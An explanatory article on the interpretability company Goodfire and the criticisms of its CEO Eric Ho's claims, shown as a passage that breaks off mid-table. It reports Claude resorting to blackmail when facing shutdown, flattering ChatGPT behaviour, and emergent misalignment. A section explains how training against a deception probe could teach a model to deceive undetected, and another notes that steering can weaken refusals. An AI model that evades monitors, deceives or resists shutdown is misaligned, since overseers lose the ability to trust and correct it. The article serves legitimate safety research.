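# Criticisms of Eric Ho's interpretability business, and the replies from Ho and Goodfire

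## What Goodfire sells and the case Eric Ho makes for it

Eric Ho is a co-founder and the chief executive of Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells research and software for looking inside neural networks and altering them. Its field is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. Engineers who train a large AI model choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the finished model follows, and mostly they cannot say what those rules are. Ho is betting that they could learn those rules and that customers will pay to know them. Some critics doubt that the methods work well enough for this, and others fear the consequences if they do.

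Ho came to the field from recruiting. In 2016, after a frustrating job search in his last year at Yale, he founded RippleMatch, an AI recruiting company, with Dan Balsam as its founding engineer. According to a company profile by Contrary Research, both left in 2023, convinced that reducing the risks of AI mattered more. That December Ho argued on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits and would bring new money into safety work. The third founder, Tom McGrath, was a researcher who had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and left Google in March 2024. The three founded Goodfire that June, with Balsam as chief technology officer and McGrath as chief scientist.

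Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Goodfire's *About Us* gives that purpose as understanding and designing superintelligent AI so that the transition to it is safe. Investors put in $7 million in 2024 and $50 million in April 2025, and the 2025 investors included Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by the investment firm B Capital, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* and SiliconANGLE (2026). By November 2026, OpenAI had explored buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

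### Basic concepts

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number. These numbers, called activations, change with the input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a concept, such as sarcasm, a programming request or the start of a gene.

A single neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Ho says concepts must share space because a language model has to compress a large part of the internet into a limited number of parameters.

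A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that learns to represent another network's activations as a short list of active features. A person or, more often, a language model then labels each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

A linear probe is a simpler tool, a classifier that learns from activations to detect one property chosen in advance. To detect personal data in a conversation, for example, an engineer collects texts with and without it and trains the probe to tell apart the activations they produce. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, for instance by turning up a feature for formal language.

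### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire's first main product, Ember, let customers use SAEs and steering through a programming interface. It launched in December 2024 for two of Meta's open Llama models, at prices from $0.35 per million tokens (word fragments) processed on the smaller model to $1.90 on the larger. Customers could search the list of features by name, or supply one set of wanted and one set of unwanted example conversations and have Ember find the features that separated them. They could then turn those features up or down. In one demonstration that Contrary Research describes, Goodfire set features for celebrity to negative values, and the altered model's output about Brad Pitt contained little more than that he was "a very interesting character". Paint with Ember, released in May 2025, applied the same idea to images. It divided an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and let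 users paint a concept, such as a dragon's wings, onto any of them.

Ember's steering worked only within a narrow range. Too little had no effect, and too much produced gibberish. Balsam later offered an explanation in *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the company's latest product. Models often arrange related concepts along curves, such as a circle for the days of the week. Pushing the activations in a straight line from Monday towards Friday takes them through the middle of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day and produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. Steering along the curve works far better, Balsam said. He still called steering "cheating" as a solution, because it proves that a mechanism matters but doesn't repair the model itself.

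The second line of business is scientific models. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, predicts the next "letter" in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot's model predicts the next piece of text. Goodfire trained SAEs on one of its layers and compared the resulting features with parts of the genome that biologists had already labelled. Many matched, including features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes and for the sites where regulatory proteins attach. These labels make genomics a good testing ground because researchers can check their interpretations against them rather than rely on intuition. Features that match no known label are harder to judge. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* (2025), an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Ho said they might be undiscovered biology or might only be steps in the model's calculations.

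Goodfire says it has made at least one new discovery, a class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease, by taking apart a model built by the company Prima Mente, which works with chemical marks on DNA. Goodfire's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

Work on language models has moved from steering towards training. According to the same page, Goodfire cut one model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by 58% by using signals from the model's internals to guide its training. Each intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as having another language model judge the answers. This is an example of what Goodfire calls intentional design, the use of interpretability tools to control what a model learns in training. In another project, the company used probes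 to detect when a model had in effect settled on an answer but was still writing out its reasoning. Stopping at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models together with their training data, described a third project in September 2026. Goodfire predicted how a round of training would change a model's behaviour, traced the unwanted changes to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

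Goodfire's main product is now Silico, an AI agent, or a group of them, that plans and runs experiments on a model and reports the results. It began as an internal tool. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents it as a tool for checking whether a prediction rests on real structure or on an accident of the data, finding faults such as undertrained parts, and improving the model once the cause of a problem is clear. A subscription costs $1,000 a month, which Balsam estimates pays for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. He said the company was not making significant money at that price. Larger customers can still hire Goodfire's researchers directly, in engagements that can reach seven figures.

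Goodfire's typical customer has changed from a developer using Ember to adjust someone else's finished model to one using Silico to train or fine-tune their own. Goodfire therefore now plays a part in how new models are made, and several of the objections to the company are based on that.

### Ho's argument

Ho made his case at length in July 2025, in the Sequoia interview and in an essay on the company's website, *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He starts with the limits of what he calls black-box methods, which judge a model only by its inputs and outputs. One of his examples is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI learned how serious the problem was from users, after release. Ho also cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail when faced with shutdown, and an incident in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself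 "MechaHitler". In the Sequoia interview he also described an experiment by the researcher Owain Evans's group, in which a model fine-tuned only on insecure computer code began to praise dictators and talk of enslaving humanity, although nobody had trained it to do so.

Some of these cases support the point better than others. Anthropic discovered the blackmail by watching how Claude behaved in an invented scenario, so black-box testing worked there. As Ho acknowledges, OpenAI's expert testers noticed before release that something about the new ChatGPT felt "off", but he says they had no way to turn that impression into a specific finding about what had changed. The examples better support a narrower but still serious criticism, that outside tests can show that something is wrong without showing what, and can miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

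Ho then argues that the missing information is available. Anyone who has a model has all its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and can record every activation, so whatever the model does is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". He compares this with neuroscience, where researchers work hard to get a signal from a single cell. A researcher studying a neural network can also change any part of it and repeat an experiment as often as the computing budget allows.

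The argument in that quotation depends on its condition, though, because having every number is different from knowing what the numbers mean. Ho gives several reasons to think that the second will follow from the first. Researchers keep finding orderly structure in models. Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations, and another group found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. The methods also seem to scale. Goodfire has applied SAEs to R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and because language models label the features, better models should make better interpreters. Finally, the field is young and tiny. Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time.

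This evidence shows that parts of large models can be understood, but not how large those parts are. Ho concedes in the essay that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained.

Ho expects three practical uses if the understanding comes. The first is auditing, which includes comparing two versions of a model to see what a round of training changed, even when nobody knows what to look for. The second is debugging, which would trace a bad answer back to the parts of the model and the training data that produced it. The third is editing, which would remove the fault and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Ho acknowledged to Sequoia that Goodfire could steer models reasonably well in some situations but had not yet "quite cracked" precise edits without side effects.

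Roelof Botha, one of the Sequoia interviewers, objected to Ho that people have used plenty of technologies, including medicines, long before they understood the science. Ho answered with the example of the steam engine. Early builders made boilers bigger and raised the pressure, and this mostly worked, but engines also blew up because nobody could calculate the right size or the safe pressure. Thermodynamics later supplied the theory, and engines became safer and much better. Ho acknowledged that the engine had set off the Industrial Revolution before the theory existed, and said that treating AI as a black box will likewise take it a long way. His point is that trial and error can make a technology powerful without showing when it becomes dangerous, and that this becomes less tolerable as AI takes over things like power grids.

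The comparison with thermodynamics illustrates well why a theory of neural networks would be valuable, but it cannot show that such a theory exists. Thermodynamics turned out to need only a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and heat. Ho's critics dispute whether anything so compact describes a network with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Ho also argues that researchers must understand AI models before the most powerful ones arrive. He takes this idea of a race between interpretability and model intelligence from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In the essay he wrote that "success is not guaranteed", but he was bolder in the interview. Asked when people would confidently understand a neural network, he named 2028, told his hosts to hold him to it, and said "we're gonna figure it all out".

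Ho has answered some objections himself and left others to his colleagues. In his essay and the Sequoia interview, he responds to doubts about whether the methods work well enough. McGrath, who wrote the company's December 2024 statement on safety, and Balsam have responded to concerns that the tools could be misused and that training a model with interpretability tools could spoil those tools as safety checks. Balsam has also responded to the charge that Goodfire speeds up AI progress. Ho appears to have made no public reply on any of these three points. On commercial pressure, Ho defended for-profit safety companies in general before Goodfire existed, but Balsam and McGrath addressed Goodfire's own growth in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026).

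## Whether the methods for reading models work well enough

To sell an understanding of models, Goodfire needs a tool that turns activations into concepts people recognise. In 2025 that tool was mainly the sparse autoencoder, which critics have tested hard. Goodfire has since begun to read a model's neurons directly, and that approach has also drawn criticism.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

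An SAE takes in the activations at one point in a model, a list of numbers written as the vector $\mathbf{x}$. Its encoder multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a table of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets anything negative to zero. The result, $\mathbf{z}$, is the feature list. It has one entry per feature, often 16 to 64 times as many entries as $\mathbf{x}$, and almost all of them should be zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the list. Each feature has its own direction (a fixed vector as long as $\mathbf{x}$), and the decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results:

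$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise a loss, averaged over a very large number of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

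The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, a number the researchers choose. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter feature lists and worse reconstructions. Some newer designs drop the second term and directly limit how many features can be active.

Suppose a model with two neurons has to store three concepts: dogs, cars and rain. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, with dogs at (1, 0), cars at (−0.5, 0.87) and rain at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three concepts, so watching it alone doesn't reveal much. An SAE with three features pointing in those directions can separate the concepts. When a text mentions only cars, the encoder compares the activations with each direction and gets −0.5 for dogs, 1 for cars and −0.5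 for rain. It sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves cars as the only active feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly.

This works because the concepts rarely occur together. If dogs and cars both appear at full strength, the same SAE assigns each half strength. If all three concepts appear, their directions cancel out and the activations look as if none had appeared.

The wrong features can also give a perfect reconstruction. Four features pointing right, left, up and down would rebuild every activation in this example. Cars would be 0.5 of "left" plus 0.87 of "up", although neither direction stands for a concept. Only the sparsity penalty counts against these features, because the two strengths add up to 1.37 instead of 1. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

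### Comparisons with linear probes

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's output against one. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task instead, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The new examples included unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and unfamiliar harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

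On the unfamiliar examples, a linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Detectors that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar examples, because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidents of the training data. The SAEs also lost relevant information, since linear probes trained on their reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar examples than probes trained on the original activations.

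The SAEs did help the team find one flaw in the training data. A feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, a clue that a detector could have exploited. The team removed the clue before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on many datasets, so its results don't depend on one task that might be a bad fit for them. It also covered four conditions that ought to suit SAEs: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAEs sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. Simpler methods could also find the dataset flaws that SAEs had seemed especially good at spotting. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan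 and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. The advantage came from pooling each feature's activations across the whole prompt, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that this pooling method didn't consistently beat probes that also use the whole prompt.

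These tests favour probes in one respect, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Ho's best argument for looking inside models is that outside tests miss behaviour nobody thought to test for, and in that case there are no labelled examples to train a probe on. The results count against SAEs as detectors, but they are weaker evidence about the value of SAEs for exploration.

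### What Google DeepMind gave up

After these results, the DeepMind team deprioritized fundamental SAE research. It kept SAEs as one of its tools and remained interested in using them to investigate mysterious failures, but Smith and colleagues doubted that SAEs would ever be a "game-changer" and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The team planned instead to explore, among other topics, comparing versions of a model, which Ho also lists among the main uses of interpretability.

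A larger change followed in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for such a problem and try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind recommends designing new methods only when these fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

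DeepMind still looks inside models but no longer aims to understand them completely. This disagreement with Ho is deeper than the one about SAEs, because he has promised complete understanding. It is less of a threat to Goodfire's current services, because the simple tools that DeepMind recommends trying first include probes. Goodfire uses probes to shorten a model's reasoning and, according to The Cognitive Revolution, has also used them to reduce hallucinations.

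### Tests with known and random features

Because there is no list of the true features in a real model, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. The researchers trained four leading types of SAE on them, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were far more common than others, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mostly the most common features, which is worrying for safety work because a dangerous behaviour may be rare.

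The results depended heavily on the design. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a similar method, clearly matched only 3 out of 3,200. The artificial features also pointed in random directions, whereas Goodfire's work on concepts that lie along curves suggests that real features are more orderly. The 7–9% figure therefore does not estimate how much an SAE finds in a real model.

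For real models, the same researchers trained SAEs in which one important part stayed fixed at random values or close to them. They compared these with fully trained SAEs on the four usual tests, with these headline scores:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Features that a language model can explain | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
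| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random SAEs could still learn a lot. In one version, the feature directions were random, but the encoder learned when to activate each feature. In another, the directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. So the features of an ordinary SAE may well be real, but the usual scores barely distinguish it from a much cruder one. This affects how much weight to give Goodfire's finding that features in Evo 2 matched labelled parts of the genome. That evidence resembles the third test in the table, and a comparison with a partly random SAE would help show how much of the match came from training.

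### Ho's replies in 2025

Ho published his essay four months after the DeepMind result and doesn't mention it. He seems never to have answered it directly in public, but he did respond to the general doubt about whether the methods work well enough.

When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked how much of the problem was solved, Ho called the result "a partial mapping" and said that the technique had "all sorts of flaws" and that the concepts were not fully clean. But he noted that the methods scale to models as large as R1, and he expected better methods to come. The essay on Goodfire's website mentions linear parameter decomposition, which tries to break a model's weights, rather than its activations, into meaningful parts. Lee Sharkey, whose group pioneered SAEs for language models, was by then working on weights at Goodfire, so the company was not relying on SAEs alone.

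Scale doesn't answer DeepMind's objection, because an SAE can run on an enormous model and still perform worse than a linear probe. Ho also told Sequoia Capital that researchers can already explain some percentage of a network by reconstructing it, and can "hill climb on that metric". The artificial-data test later showed a weakness in this plan, since most of the SAEs reconstructed 71% of the variation but missed more than 90% of the features. The appeal to better methods is harder to criticize, but nobody could test it until those methods existed.

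Ho's prediction for 2028 also depends on these methods. Huang asked about understanding a network's features, circuits (groups of features that work together) and weights. Ho said the answer might not take that form and might need "a reconceptualization" of what a model's basic units are. So the prediction could still come true if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail. It is also hard to check, because Ho didn't say what would count as having figured a network out.

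### Goodfire's turn to neurons

In their March 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam and McGrath described a shift at Goodfire from SAEs to the geometry of activations. In October Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped start the field at OpenAI, proposed a more radical change. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition and could read most neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

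Much of the early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata and Chris Olah also published a circuit in which the model seemed to store a car feature in dog-detecting neurons for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata has since re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

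Cammarata offers a different explanation, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and, during training, comes to detect related patterns, then patterns related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected unrelated patterns.

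To test whether InceptionV1's neurons had to be so hard to interpret, Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. Neurons in smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but they represented coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car in one neuron. For Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

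Those figures are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, but it drew a great deal of attention, including from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Ho attributed superposition to compression, and told Sequoia in 2025 that the field had "mostly" resolved it by using SAEs to unscramble neurons. Cammarata agrees that networks have limited space but thinks they respond by grouping related things. If he is correct, Ember's SAEs were a detour, and DeepMind was right to doubt them.

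Part of Ho's account could still hold. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the idea that a network stores extra concepts from the observation that single neurons respond to several things. A network could store extra concepts in combinations of neurons even if each neuron responded mainly to one thing. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is an open question. Ho does not appear to have explained publicly how the new view fits with his earlier one.

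### The evidence for reading neurons

In November, McGrath, Cammarata and three colleagues published more systematic tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%, so most of what these neurons do happens when they fire strongly.

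The researchers also grouped each neuron's firings by the other parts of the network involved. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using that description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage made the neuron fire or was random text. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitute could repair.

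The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. A description that gets only the general topic right could pass, and texts that nearly activate the neuron would be a harder test. The 73% is better evidence because it concerns what the neuron does for the model, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues say some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they have several unrelated roles.

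Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron became active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire, but used their own methods.

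### Objections to the neuron results

Some critics think the claims go beyond the evidence. Christopher Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. But in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which he wrote for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, Potts said that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. Nanda found Cammarata's essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay misleads the public. All three commented before the November paper appeared.

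Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't directly conflict, because a researcher could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still not know how the neurons produce an answer together. The difficulty of working that out depends partly on how many neurons take part. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured this in 23 open models by allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire's test and counting the neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number grew with model size in all four families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

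The same study questions Goodfire's sparsity figure, which comes from a single model and leaves out an expert that is always switched on. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better way of choosing neurons lowers this to 12%. Goodfire's claim that most activations are dispensable still holds. The growing number of neurons is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to follow a large model's reasoning by hand. Goodfire uses AI agents for this work, so the number may be manageable, but the published tests mostly concern one neuron at a time.

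A further objection, from testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that the neuron descriptions should be tested on patterns the model has never seen, on gibberish and on jailbreaks. This is a fair request given Ho's own argument, because the failures he most wants to catch are the ones ordinary text doesn't reveal.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested neuron methods in a practical comparison much like DeepMind's, using neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, the neurons needed no labels, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, where nobody may know in advance what to label.

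## Whether changing models from the inside invites misuse or weakens safety checks

Goodfire has sold ways to change models as well as read them, first by steering them while they run and later by controlling what they learn in training. Steering could help someone weaken a model's safeguards, and training with interpretability tools could make those tools unreliable for checking whether a model is safe.

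### Steering and misuse

Paint with Ember, Goodfire's image tool, shows how steering works in a harmless setting. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, which Ho co-wrote, describes the steps. The image model holds a separate vector of activations for each of a picture's 256 patches, and an SAE breaks each vector into a few of 10,240 possible features. Many features are too narrow to paint with (none stood for a whole cat's head, for instance), so the tool groups features that occur together into larger concepts, such as "galloping horse". When a user paints the horse onto a patch, the tool strengthens that group of features there, and the model builds the picture from the altered activations. Some features affect how things relate to each other. When users painted a fighting-stance feature between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their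 teeth.

At Ember's launch, Goodfire demonstrated software that detected signs of a jailbreak and steered the language model by strengthening its feature for refusing. Steering can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

McGrath acknowledged the risk of misuse in the safety statement that Goodfire published with Ember. The company had removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and it filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. These measures covered only the hosted service. In January 2025 Goodfire let anyone download the SAEs behind Ember. Its announcement, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, which Ho co-wrote, describes no similar filter. Goodfire retired the hosted service in February 2026, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer.

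Ho doesn't appear to have answered the misuse objection in public, but two of his remarks to Sequoia Capital in 2025 bear on it. He acknowledged a lack of precise edits, which would have limited Ember's value to attackers as well as customers. He also said it was "relatively easy" to remove propaganda from a DeepSeek model by training it on more data. Retraining can also change a model's safeguards, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it without Goodfire's help. Outsiders can't steer a closed model unless its owner gives them access to the activations. Ember therefore probably added little to what a determined person could already do.

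That argument is weaker for Silico, because an agent that plans and runs experiments could reduce the skill needed to alter a model. McGrath's statement was about Ember. Removing features from a fixed list wouldn't restrain customers who bring their own models and data.

### How intentional design works

Ho told Sequoia Capital that he wanted to shape a model throughout its training, as a gardener shapes a bonsai. In February 2026, McGrath explained how this might work in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. His example is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. McGrath wants the model to learn the maths without picking up the pirate talk.

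Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how training should adjust a model's weights, also produces a gradient at each point inside the model. This is a vector that shows how the loss would respond to small changes in the activations there. McGrath uses it to give each SAE feature a score for how strongly a text affects it:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{i,t}\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}_t)$$

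Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $z_{i,t}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient at token $t$. The dot product measures how closely the direction and the gradient line up. The formula multiplies this by the feature's strength and averages the result over the text.

Suppose a text has two tokens. The pirate feature has strength 2 at the first and 0 at the second, and its dot products with the gradient are −0.3 and −0.5. Its score is (2 × −0.3 + 0 × −0.5) / 2 = −0.3. The negative sign means a stronger pirate feature would have lowered the loss, so training on this text pushes the model towards pirate speech.

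In McGrath's example, training also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with maths. Because each feature has a plain-language label, a request such as "stop talking like a pirate" can be used to identify the changes to leave out. McGrath imagines a language model making these choices for every training example, guided by a written set of principles. He concedes that the pirate problem has other solutions, such as writing maths solutions in ordinary English, but his method would need no additional data and could help with unwanted lessons that nobody had anticipated.

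McGrath says the simplest way to keep a model from learning pirate speech, deleting its direction from the gradient, eventually fails. The training text is still full of pirate words, and predicting them badly still raises the loss, so the rest of the gradient keeps pushing the model toward other ways of producing them, until it represents pirate speech in a direction the deletion doesn't cover.

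McGrath says that other algorithms can make the selection, and he describes their shared principle as "not fighting backprop". Preventative steering, one of the methods he cites as an inspiration, adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, so the model has less need to learn pirate speech itself to fit the pirate text. The trait is no longer added after training. McGrath says Goodfire's current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

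### The "most forbidden technique"

Some AI safety researchers call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model can lower the penalty by becoming honest, or by deceiving in ways the probe doesn't detect. If it learns to evade the probe, the developer sees a good score and can no longer tell that it is wrong.

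This objection affects Ho's own plans, because careless editing could make audits of a model worthless. The technique also conflicts with Amodei's proposal to use interpretability as a test set, which developers would keep out of training and use only to check the finished model. In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a LessWrong thread about Goodfire's $150 million funding round, one critic predicted that the company would make interpretability harder overall by training against the available measures.

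Ho appears to have made no public reply, but McGrath answered in his essay. He agrees that simple versions of the technique fail in this way. His first solution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained writes an answer, the copy processes it, and the probe is applied to the copy's activations. The model being trained can't evade the probe by rearranging its own activations, because the probe is never applied to them during training. It would have to write text that misleads the copy.

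This protection has a drawback that McGrath doesn't discuss. The copy receives only the text, so it can help detect a false statement but can't directly reveal the student's reasons for making it. If two students wrote the same answer, one honestly and one only because it had detected a test, the copy would produce the same activations for both.

McGrath's second proposal is to use one set of tools in training and another for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and he suggests SAEs and methods that break down a model's weights. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so the testing tools can be slow and use a lot of compute. They might include AI agents that investigate a model at length, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

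The split works only if a model that learns to escape the first set of tools doesn't also escape the second. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions, such as superposition, about how models represent concepts, so a single change in the model could defeat several of them. He has more confidence in oracles and agents because they can recognise a wider range of patterns. His colleague Cammarata later argued that researchers can read most neurons directly. Doing so might provide another independent check, but only if Goodfire doesn't also use neurons in training.

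McGrath calls all these solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier model. In the LessWrong thread, he added that he would endorse using the technique in a frontier training run only if researchers found a strong way to separate training from testing.

### The hallucination experiment

McGrath's main evidence is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study that Goodfire published the same month. The researchers tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, using about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and marked each one as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train two monitoring probes, one to find claims and one to estimate whether each claim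 was false.

When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it in a separate context. Two more probes, running on the frozen copy, scored the quality of the retraction or correction. These scores were the reward for reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The original Gemma also checked that each response was readable and on topic. Training lasted 360 steps.

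In the best version, Gemma drafted 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes helped to choose among them. The 58% fall in hallucinations came from three sources:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Inserting corrections into an answer improved the rest of it | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions dealt with false claims | 13 |

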